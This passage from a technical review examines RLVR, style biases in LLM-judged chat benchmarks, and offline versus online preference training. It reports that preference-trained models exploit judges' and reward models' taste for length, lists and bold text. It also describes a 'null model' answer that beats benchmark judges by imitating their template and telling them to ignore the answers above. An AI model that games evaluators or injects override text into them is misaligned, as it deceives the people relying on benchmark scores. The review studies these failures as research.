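| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After RLVR, one model's accuracy on MATH500 more than doubled, but the share of problems it could solve given enough attempts hardly changed. Some of the accuracy gain probably came from better formatting, because the base model got no examples in its prompt and base models often wrote badly formatted answers. Another RLVR-trained model, given enough attempts, solved 19 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, all of them among the 23 that its base model solved.

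Lucky guesses could inflate such numbers, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, also found that after RLVR, more questions lost a verified success than gained one.

The usual explanation is that a model trained with RLVR learns nothing from a problem when every sampled answer is wrong. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts this for standard RLVR but argues that adding a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that both sides are right about different stages, because early training narrows the range of problems a model can solve and prolonged training widens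 it. If so, 450 steps may have been too few to see the second stage.

A different objection is that RLVR does more than make probable answers more probable. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this on 120 AIME problems, where GRPO had raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. They sampled from a sharpened version of the base model, which favors answers to which the model already assigns high probability. A variant that sharpened only selected positions scored 9.8%, no better than ordinary sampling. On the easier MATH-500 problems, sharpening helped by two to four points, far less than GRPO. The sampling method often failed to finish long answers, so the AIME result is not a clean test. Still, the result fits the theory, since the ideal RLHF solution reweights answers by their reward, and a correct answer may be unlikely under the base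 model.

Zhang and colleagues then had the base model write, but substituted the trained model's top choice wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, in line with the substitution experiments in *Sparse but Critical*. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, was enough alone to raise accuracy to 13.2%. This one stylistic word therefore produced about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. The rest depended on later choices, and fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce it.

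### Why a latent ability may still need training

Pass@256 barely measures reliability. If attempts are independent, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so it scores nearly as high as a model that always solves it.

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the answer. The chance of success depends on the reliability of each step as follows:

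| Each step correct | One attempt | At least one of 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 95% |
| 90% | 12% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 82% | almost 100% |

Training that raises a model's success rate on each step from 80% to 99% takes it from almost always failing a long problem to usually solving it, but under pass@256 this looks like mere sharpening. Raising the rate from 50% to 80% looks like a new ability, even though the underlying change is of the same kind. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that RLVR creates new abilities by making the model better at sub-tasks it can already solve, until it can chain them together. Much of the dispute therefore seems to depend on how well the base model performs before this training and how many attempts the evaluator allows.

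Someone who asks a question once needs the right answer on the first attempt. Extra attempts help only if the correct answer can be recognized, for example by running the code or checking an answer key. Taking the most common answer doesn't work when the correct one appears 1% of the time and some wrong one appears more often. Unless a prompt or a checker fixes the problem, the model itself has to change. The hypothesis could therefore be right that the ability came from pretraining but wrong to imply that little remains to be learned.

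But that training doesn't have to be online. Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Its pass@k was well above its base model's at every $k$ they tried. Offline imitation had thus extended the range of problems the model could solve, which their online RLVR runs had failed to do. The fixed dataset contained solutions that the smaller model would rarely or never have found on its own, and that DeepSeek-R1 had learned to write through reinforcement learning.

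## What chat benchmarks reward

A chat judge that responds mainly to style could rate two models equally even if online training had taught one much more than offline training had taught the other. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena both offer style-adjusted scores, and the size of the adjustments gives a first estimate of how much style affects the results.

### Estimating a win rate at equal length

Dubois and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline model on AlpacaEval 2, a one-line instruction to answer either as briefly or in as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% with the brief answers and 64.3% with the detailed ones.

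Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences for each model:

$$P(\text{model beats baseline}) = \sigma\big(\theta + \phi\,\tanh(\Delta/s) + \psi\,\gamma_x\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $\Delta$ is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The term $\gamma_x$ measures how hard instruction $x$ is for the baseline, and $\psi$ measures how much that difficulty matters for the evaluated model. Because the tanh function flattens out, increasing an already large length difference has little further effect. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set $\Delta$ to zero and average the predictions over all 805 instructions.

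For example, suppose $\phi = 1$, the other terms are zero, and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The judge prefers it 68% of the time, but the length-controlled win rate is 50%.

With the correction, telling GPT-4 Turbo to be brief or detailed moved its score only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which writes fairly short answers, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places on the leaderboard. Snorkel's preference-trained Mistral model, which wrote more than twice as much, dropped from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. Several other open models with preference training also fell, which fits the idea that they had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

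Correcting for length can also remove real improvements. If training teaches a model to explain a step it used to skip, its answers get longer and better, and the regression may attribute some of the gain to length. The correction also doesn't adjust for any other aspect of style.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site's operators added four features to that model: the length of an answer and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. (Chatbots produce the last three with Markdown, a simple markup language.) The model becomes

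$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

where $\beta$ is a model's rating after the adjustment and $z_k$ is the normalized value of $(f_A - f_B)/(f_A + f_B)$ for feature $k$. Dividing by the sum means that 20 tokens against 40 counts as a big difference and 500 against 520 as a tiny one.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalization gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival's wins about 56% of the time. That is a modest advantage, but the models were close enough together for it to change many ranks:

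| Model | All prompts | All prompts, style control | Hard prompts | Hard prompts, style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini had ranked level with or above much larger models, but they lost most of that standing. LMSYS acknowledges that the method is observational. Writing out a chain of reasoning can make an answer both longer and more accurate, and the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of accuracy.

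The operators have kept extending the method. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and emotional tone to the list of features. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site found in 2026 that voters in a new type of comparison favored the answer on the left. They also favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. The site corrected for both biases in the same way.

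### Imitating ChatGPT's style

People voting on Chatbot Arena also like long, well-formatted answers, so this isn't only a flaw of automatic judges. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed that style alone can earn a model high ratings from people. They ran SFT on GPT-2 and LLaMA base models with up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, mostly shared online by users. About 70 crowd workers compared the resulting models' answers with ChatGPT's own on 255 new prompts and rated around 70% of them as equal or better.

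Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, gave a very different picture:

| Model | No fine-tuning | ChatGPT conversations | Synthetic factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. Training on the conversations had made the models worse at factual questions, but they learned the style almost completely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, and the model trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. A second sample from ChatGPT matched the first only 83% of the time, so the trained model had almost no room to get closer. An authoritative tone appeared in 57% of the base model's answers and in 99% of answers after training on 20 million tokens.

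In one example, a user asks how actor-critic algorithms, a family of reinforcement learning methods, improve on an older method called REINFORCE. The imitation model opens with an overview, lists the differences and ends with a summary, just like ChatGPT, but everything it says about the differences is wrong. A crowd worker would need to know the field to notice. (Gudibande and colleagues had removed coding prompts because crowd workers can't reliably review them.)

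These results fit the superficial alignment hypothesis well, and Gudibande and colleagues conclude that capabilities come mainly from pretraining. The last column of the table fits slightly less well. Training on 6,000 synthetic questions in the style of the test brought the larger model most of the way to ChatGPT's score, so fine-tuning can improve factual answers when the data target them. Human ratings were about as high with a little imitation data as with a lot, which suggests that style plateaued. The ratings don't show whether content also plateaued, because raters who miss factual errors would also miss improvements in content.

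### Changing one thing at a time

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) had automatic judges rate Arena-Hard answers for style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, as well as overall. Across a set of models, and averaged over four judges, the overall rating had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness.

The figure for style may overstate how much style affects the overall rating. The same judge gives all the ratings at once, so a good overall impression may raise the style rating. The figure for correctness is also high, at 0.88, so the judge is not indifferent to it.

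Their other experiment avoids this problem by altering the answers of one strong model and measuring what share of its score it lost. Making the wording repetitive lowered the score by 8%. Changing one important fact in every answer, for instance from "always" to "never", lowered it by 13%. Compressing the answers as much as possible without dropping any factual claims lowered it by 63%, and a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The changes aren't equally large, since a wrong fact affects one sentence and sarcasm affects all of them. Still, a benchmark whose scores fall only 13% when every answer contains a serious error will miss many differences in accuracy. Wu and Aji similarly found in *Style Over Substance* that judges could favor answers with factual errors over answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

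Feuer and colleagues also measured what DPO did to three Llama-3-8B models that had already had SFT. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a fixed collection of answers by various models with ratings by GPT-4, so this was offline training:

| SFT dataset | Arena-Hard before DPO | Arena-Hard after DPO | World knowledge before DPO | World knowledge after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 | 12.4 | 25.5 | 24.5 |
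| Magpie | 18.0 | 40.8 | 23.6 | 21.8 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 | 13.8 | 23.2 | 21.4 |

The Arena-Hard score more than doubled in two cases while accuracy on knowledge tests fell slightly, so an offline method evidently raised the judge's scores without making the model more knowledgeable. Not all of the Magpie model's improvement was cosmetic, though, because it also gained five points on safety tests.

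The reverse happened with SFT. As the datasets grew, scores for knowledge, instruction following and safety rose, but Arena-Hard scores did not. This is the most direct evidence that a chat benchmark can fail to reflect a real improvement.

### Constant answers that win

The most extreme scores come from *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which tested a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant answer to every prompt. The null model reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, 83.0% on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, at least matching the best legitimate models of the time on all three.

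However, this result is weak evidence about style, because the winning text imitates the layout of the judge's own instructions. It includes an instruction to ignore the answers above, followed by a fake task ("Output nothing") and two empty answers. The judge confuses which texts to compare and picks the wrong label. Zheng and colleagues also tried constant answers that merely sounded persuasive or claimed to meet every criterion, but their win rate on AlpacaEval 2 stayed below 1%. GPT-4 could therefore detect that a polished answer had nothing to do with the question.

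Length control raised the cheat's score. Without an optimized prefix, the cheat had a win rate of 59.5% before the correction and 76.8% after it, because its text was short and the regression adjusts for length.

### How training exploits a biased reward

All this concerns finished models. During preference training, the scores usually come from a reward model, which can have its own biases. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens to these biases.

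GPT-4 Turbo compared answers containing a certain kind of formatting with copies that had only that formatting removed. It preferred the original in 89.5% of pairs for bold text, 75.8% for lists and 86.8% for emojis. An indifferent judge would be near 50%. Human voters also favored bold text and lists, but less strongly, and showed no such preference for emojis.

Next they trained a reward model on preference data from which they had removed every example with bold text or lists. This model preferred lists in 51% of test pairs. They then added pairs in which the only difference was a list. These made up 0.7% of the data, or at most about 500 pairs, and raised the preference for lists to 77.5%. The same share of pairs with bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

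Finally, they trained a Llama-3-8B SFT model against a reward model with both biases. In the offline arm, the SFT model wrote five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, the reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained on those pairs. In the iterative arm, they split the prompts into three rounds of 20,000 and had the latest model write each round's answers. After one round, the iterative model used about as much bold text and as many lists as the offline model after all 60,000 prompts, and after three rounds it used far more. The PPO model also used more of both than the offline DPO model, and best-of-n sampling exploited the biases too.

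This comparison is better controlled than most, because both DPO arms used the same starting model, reward model and number of scored answers, and in both the model being trained wrote the answers. But besides following a different schedule, the iterative runs reset the reference model every round, which let the model drift further from where it started, and PPO had a weaker KL penalty. Some of the extra formatting may come from those choices.

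A reward model can be accurate without favoring particular formatting. Zhang and colleagues trained one with two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting, and discarded the formatting output. The model's preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 54%, while its accuracy on a standard test stayed the same or improved.

### What newer judges have fixed

Most of these experiments used GPT-4 models from 2023 and 2024, and some of the flaws have since shrunk. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave the same tests to two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and to five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They counted how often an irrelevant change altered the verdict, then subtracted how often the verdict changed when they resent the same prompt.

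Swapping the order of the answers altered 37% and 21% of the older judges' verdicts by this measure, but at most 6% for the 2026 judges. Padding now counts against an answer, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded it. Sensitivity to emotional tone and to invented citations hasn't decreased. On questions with a known answer, the 2026 judges picked the better of two answers 94% to 98% of the time, and only 77% to 84% after rewrites that added padding or emotion. (The rewrites may also have made answers less clear, in which case a changed verdict isn't always a mistake.)

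Lukassen and colleagues didn't test Markdown. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, did, on slightly older judges and with pairs of answers that had the same content. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other:

| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
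| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people who looked at 30 of the Markdown pairs preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five LLM judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Soumik also reports negligible position bias for all five judges, but the test was easy to pass because it used two identical answers and allowed a tie. GPT-4o passed it, although swapping the order of real answers changed at least 21% of its verdicts in the other study. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also found that strong judges and reward models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, remain highly susceptible to several biases.

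Judges have improved most clearly on position bias, but this improvement matters least here because AlpacaEval already randomizes the order of the responses and Arena-Hard uses both orders. Better judges also don't correct published scores that came from GPT-4 Turbo.

### Agreement with human voters

Defenders can argue that these benchmarks reflect human preferences. Controlling for length raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval 2 and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. If the goal is an assistant that people like, a benchmark should also measure their preference for clear formatting.

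This agreement is good evidence that the scores mean something, but weaker evidence that offline training matches online RLHF. The 38 models range from very weak to very strong, and almost any sensible test would rank them similarly. A comparison of training methods uses two versions of one model, perhaps only a few points apart. Agreement with voters also doesn't imply agreement with tests of knowledge and reasoning. Across eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena, but only 0.51 between Arena-Hard and LiveBench, a collection of questions with definite answers. Both correlations are rough estimates because the sample is so small.

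Chat benchmarks also include technical prompts, but a mathematics prompt tests mathematics only if the judge checks the answer. On Chatbot Arena in mid-2025, 26% of prompts involved coding and 7% mathematics, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. On GSM8K, GPT-4o preferred one model's answers 84.4% of the time, even though that model solved only 14.7% of the problems. Feuer and colleagues also replaced Arena-Hard's technical questions with ones from forums such as AskHistorians, and the ranking of models barely changed. It would probably have changed more if the technical questions had been testing technical skill.

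### Why a biased judge doesn't imply a tie

It's tempting to conclude that style-loving judges explain offline parity. But a taste for style can also create a gap. Suppose the log-odds that a judge prefers the online model's answer to the offline model's are

$$w_s\,\Delta_s + w_c\,\Delta_c$$

where $\Delta_s$ and $\Delta_c$ are the online model's leads in style and content, and the weights $w_s$ and $w_c$ say how much the judge cares about each. With $w_s = 1$ and $w_c = 0.1$, the online model's win rate would be:

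| Lead in style | Lead in content | Online win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 65% |
| −0.1 | 1 | 50% |

In the top row, the online model has a real advantage that doesn't show up in the judge's ratings. On 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% can be as large as 1.8 points, so 52% would look like a tie. In the second row, the online model's content is no better, but it wins by a wide margin because it has learned more of the style that the judge rates highly.

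A tie therefore requires the two models to have about the same style and the judge's scores to depend little on content. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the styles don't match automatically. When the reward model and the benchmark's judge both give higher scores to bold text and lists, online training should score higher on the benchmark even if it teaches the model nothing useful. If the judge gives lower scores to padded answers, as the 2026 models do, exploiting the reward model in the same way could make online training look worse.

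Offline training can match online RLHF if its data already show the style strongly enough, as GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback may have done for Feuer and colleagues' models. The style argument assumes that the data do this, and the evidence supports its claim that judges reward style.

Length control helps with only some of these cases. It should shrink the online model's lead when that lead comes from longer answers, but not when it comes from bold text. It also can't reveal an improvement in content that didn't affect the judge's ratings. To detect such an improvement, evaluators have to test the same two models on questions whose answers they can check.

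## Offline against online training on chat

The developers of Llama 3 and Tülu 3, two well-documented families of open models, tried PPO and then chose DPO. Because DPO is usually classed as an offline method, their choices are often cited as evidence that offline training is good enough, but neither recipe was fully offline.

### Why Llama 3 and Tülu 3 used DPO

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that DPO needed less compute than PPO on large models and performed better, especially on IFEval. But Meta collected its preference data in rounds and trained mainly on the newest batches, whose answers came from the best models of earlier rounds. The data were therefore fairly close to what the model in training would write. This is a form of iterative DPO, so the result is only weak evidence of how well DPO would work on a single fixed dataset.

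Meta also changed the loss so that it ignored special formatting tokens, such as the one that ends an answer, and kept the probability of the preferred answers from falling.

The choice of loss also mattered in *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI. The team tried ordinary DPO, a variant without a reference model called SimPO, and length-normalized DPO, and only the last improved on the SFT model overall. Length-normalized DPO divides each answer's log-probability ratio by the answer's length in tokens, so a long answer can't get a large implicit reward just by being long. It also did best overall in a comparison that included PPO. The final run took 10 hours on 8 Nvidia H100s for the 8-billion-parameter model and 19 hours on 64 H100s for the 70-billion-parameter model. Some of the preference mixes the team tested included answers from Tülu 3's own SFT model.

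These are good reasons to use DPO, but they don't clearly show that offline training matches online training on chat. IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, and an overall average also includes tests of skills other than chat. PPO is also harder to tune, so a team that already has a good DPO recipe may never find out how well PPO could have done.

### Ties among offline methods

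The claim that preference methods all produce similar results has better support when the methods are all offline. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared eight offline losses, with at least 24 combinations of settings for each. Four of the losses, including DPO, are pairwise, which means they depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores. The other four are pointwise, which means they raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected answer's score separately.

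On a forum-post summarization task with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, seven of the eight methods won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons, and the eighth won 87.2%. On chat, the 3-billion-parameter models were also too close to separate. With Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise methods did better on Arena-Hard, scoring between 19.0% and 21.5%, while the pointwise methods scored between 13.5% and 17.3%.

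How close two methods look also depends on the benchmark. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), a new offline variant beat DPO by 0.55 points on AlpacaEval 2 but by 3.7 points on Arena-Hard. Both were used to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same dataset.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also varied the amount of SFT before preference training. With 5% to 10% of the UltraChat conversations (roughly 10,000 to 21,000), the final models reached at least 95% of the AlpacaEval 2 score they got with all 208,000. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, at least for the SFT stage.

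None of these experiments included online training, and Gorbatovski and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not carry over to it. Similar results across offline losses mostly show that the exact formula matters little once the data are fixed.

Changing the data can matter more than changing the loss. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) kept the DPO loss and all settings constant and varied the preference dataset. Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.5% on IFEval after SFT and between 69.9% and 80.4% after DPO, depending on the dataset. Three of the five datasets lowered the score. The study didn't use a chat judge, and the datasets differ in size and subject as well as quality. Still, online training changes the data, so similar results across losses are a poor guide to what it can add.

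### Online training at equal distance from the starting model

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) made the first thorough attempt to explain the gap between offline and online training, in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They compared the two at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. Matching the divergence matters because, under both kinds of training, win rates rise at first as the model moves away from its starting point, then fall as it exploits errors in its training signal. A comparison at one arbitrary checkpoint could measure one method at its peak and the other past it.

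The experiments used four datasets, which were OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness conversations, Anthropic's harmlessness conversations, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena. A preference model with 11 billion parameters relabeled each dataset in place of human judges. The offline arm trained directly on these labels. The online arm used them to train a smaller preference model, which then labeled new pairs of answers. Both arms used the IPO loss, a relative of DPO that pulls the gap between the two log-probability ratios towards a fixed target. Most of the models had only 770 million parameters.

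Online training generally did better at equal KL divergence, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. This was despite an advantage for the offline arm, since Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training. They then tested five possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training sees a wider range of answers | Save all the answers from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
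| The answers in the offline data are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online model | Only slightly better than SFT |
| Offline models are worse at telling good answers from bad | Compare each model's accuracy as a judge with its win rate | Little correlation |
| The contrast between two answers causes the trouble | Use SFT on the better answer of each pair | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
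| The models are too small | Train models with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffling experiment is the most informative. Without shuffling, an offline run on the saved answers repeats the online run exactly, because the same starting model is trained on the same data in the same order. Full shuffling keeps every answer but breaks the match between the answers and the model's current state. A little shuffling did no harm, so the match only has to be approximate. The experiment counts against explaining the gap by coverage alone, if coverage means only which answers are in the dataset.

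Chatbot Arena is the exception, and it fits the style explanation. Offline training on shuffled online data came close to online training there. With SFT on the winning answers, training on the ordinary offline data did about as well as online training or slightly better. Tang and colleagues suggest that imitating the winners may be enough for this dataset. However, Anthropic's helpfulness data also consist of conversations with an assistant, and online training's lead there was among the largest. So even within this one study, offline training doesn't match online training on chat in general.

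In their last experiment, Tang and colleagues varied the source of the answers. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model than when both came from later stages of an online run. They conclude that keeping the data close to the SFT model is the most effective way to improve offline data. But the original pairs did about as well as the best of the new ones. Those original pairs were already close to the SFT model, which had trained on the same answers, and offline training on them had still done worse than online training. Closeness to the SFT model therefore seems to narrow the gap but isn't enough to eliminate it.

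### Closing the gap by changing the loss

Liu and colleagues show how much can change while the dataset stays the same. They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct with the DPO, GRPO and KTO losses. KTO is a relative of DPO that uses answers labeled good or bad instead of pairs. Offline training used about 10,000 pairs from a fixed dataset, while online training sampled eight new answers per prompt and paired the best with the worst. Both used ArmoRM as the reward model and took prompts from the same collection. GPT-4.1 was the judge on AlpacaEval 2.

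Online training had 1.3 to 1.6 times the length-controlled win rate of offline training. The gap then disappeared when Liu and colleagues trained on the same offline data with a modified loss, which they call the humanline variant. The table gives length-controlled win rates, with uncorrected ones in brackets:

| Starting model and loss | Offline | Offline, humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, KTO | 17.4% (14.1%) | 22.2% (14.7%) | 22.5% (19.5%) |
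| Llama3-8B, DPO | 18.1% (16.1%) | 24.8% (20.2%) | 25.0% (23.0%) |
| Llama3-8B, GRPO | 15.5% (12.6%) | 25.2% (18.1%) | 25.1% (18.8%) |
| Gemma2-27B, DPO | 56.6% (45.2%) | 67.5% (61.4%) | 66.5% (74.2%) |

The humanline variant makes two changes. The first, called syncing, replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model every $k$ steps, just after computing the loss and before updating the parameters. At $k = 1$, the reference model is always one update behind the current model, whereas in ordinary offline DPO it never changes.

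The DPO formula shows why this could make a large difference. The weight on a pair's gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the preferred answer's lead in implicit reward. At the start, $m = 0$ and $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5. Once the lead reaches 3, $\sigma(-m)$ is about 0.05 and the pair has little further effect. Syncing brings the lead back to nearly zero, which restores most of the pair's original weight. After syncing, the loss still limits how far the model moves in each step, but it no longer keeps it close to the starting model.

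The second change is to clip the ratio between each token's probability under the current model and its probability under the reference model. If the ratio is below 0.22 or above 4.48, the training program replaces it with the nearer limit before computing the loss, so the token has no influence on the update. PPO and GRPO already clip inside their objectives, but DPO and KTO do not.

Syncing accounted for most of the improvement, but offline training matched online training only with both changes. The timing of the copy also mattered. Copying the model after the update worked much worse, although it is closer to what happened between rounds in the online runs. So a moving reference model alone probably doesn't explain why online training did better.

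Liu and colleagues derived these changes from prospect theory, a behavioral economics theory of how people misjudge probabilities, for instance by giving too much weight to extreme outcomes. They argue that online sampling and clipping both bring the training data closer to what people think the model is likely to write. They assume, but don't test, that people misjudge a model's answers the way they misjudge gambles. The results don't depend on this theory, and the changes may work simply because they make better use of old data.

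The method also doesn't work on just any dataset. Liu and colleagues found that the average log-probability of an answer's tokens under the starting model was a good guide to whether the data would be useful. Training on the least probable quarter of the data, with averages from −1.03 to −0.36, gave significantly worse results. An average of −0.36 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 70%, so the useful answers were ones that the model already found quite predictable. Gemma2-27B, for example, matched online training with answers from the smaller Gemma2-9B but reached only 56.3% with answers from Llama3-8B. (This comparison also changes the quality of the answers, so it isn't a pure test of predictability.)

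Two details make the parity less impressive. The "online" arm refreshed its data only every 32 steps, which is semi-online on Lanchantin and colleagues' scale, although Liu and colleagues report that refreshing at every step gave worse results. The parity also holds only for length-controlled win rates. Without length control, online training beat the humanline variant by 2.8 points with DPO on Llama3-8B and by 12.9 points on Gemma2-27B.

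The humanline variant also helped on mathematics. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO and compared sampling at every step with sampling 64 times as many answers every 64 steps. Sampling less often made ordinary GRPO significantly worse. With clipping and syncing every 12 to 24 steps, it matched the model trained with sampling at every step, and both solved about 59% of MATH500. Syncing at every step made training collapse. The total number of answers was the same, but training had to stop and wait for new ones less often. The training was not offline, because the model still wrote a fresh batch every 64 steps. On chat, where the data were fixed, humanline GRPO ran more than six times as fast as the online version.

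### When another model's answers work better

If closeness to the model were all that mattered, a model's own answers would always make the best training data. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, found that this depends on the model. They ran one round of DPO on pairs from UltraFeedback, whose answers came from various other models, or on pairs that the starting model had written itself. A small preference model, PairRM, labeled both sets. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

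| Starting model | Before DPO | After DPO on other models' answers | After DPO on its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT only) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

Both kinds of training are offline within a round, so the table isolates the effect of who wrote the answers.

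Other models' answers were better training data for Zephyr in the first round. After a first round on those answers, a second round on its own answers raised Zephyr's win rate by 12.5 points, compared with 3.0 points for another round on the old pairs. But when Zephyr trained on its own answers first, other models' answers were still better for the second round.

Sun and colleagues conclude that training has two stages. At first, a model needs diverse examples to learn what people prefer, and later it needs high-quality answers near the ones it already gives. To tell which stage a model is in, they use PairRM to compare its answers with those in the dataset. If the dataset's answers win more often, the model should train on them. Otherwise, it should train on its own. This rule picked the better data in most cases, but not for Zephyr after a first round of training on its own answers.

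A simpler account is that a model can't learn much from comparisons between its own answers if both are poor. This partly agrees with the style explanation. The average length of Zephyr's answers more than doubled after training on other models' answers, but rose by only about half after training on its own. Zephyr evidently learned from UltraFeedback to give fuller answers, which it had rarely done before. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had less to gain from such examples because it had already been through Meta's post-training.

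To separate diversity from quality, Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better but less varied than UltraFeedback's. Training on these answers raised the win rate by 5.4 points in the first round, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. In a second round after UltraFeedback, it added 8.6 points, about two-thirds of the improvement from Zephyr's own answers at that stage. The comparison uses only two datasets, which may differ in other ways.

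### What a separate preference model adds

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) asked how much of the online advantage comes from using a separate preference or reward model. They compared offline and iterative DPO on Pythia 2.8B, starting both from the same human conversations and preference labels. They used a reward model based on Mistral-7B to label the preferences and later to judge the results.

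They also built an offline method, DP3O, which trains a preference model on the fixed data but never samples new answers. DPO uses a label that marks one answer in each pair as the winner. DP3O mixes that label with the preference model's estimate of how likely that answer was to win. If the estimate is 60% and the two are weighted equally, the model trains towards a probability of 80% instead of 100%. Pairs whose label could easily have been reversed therefore have less influence.

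| Method | No wrong labels | 30% of labels flipped | 45% of labels flipped | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

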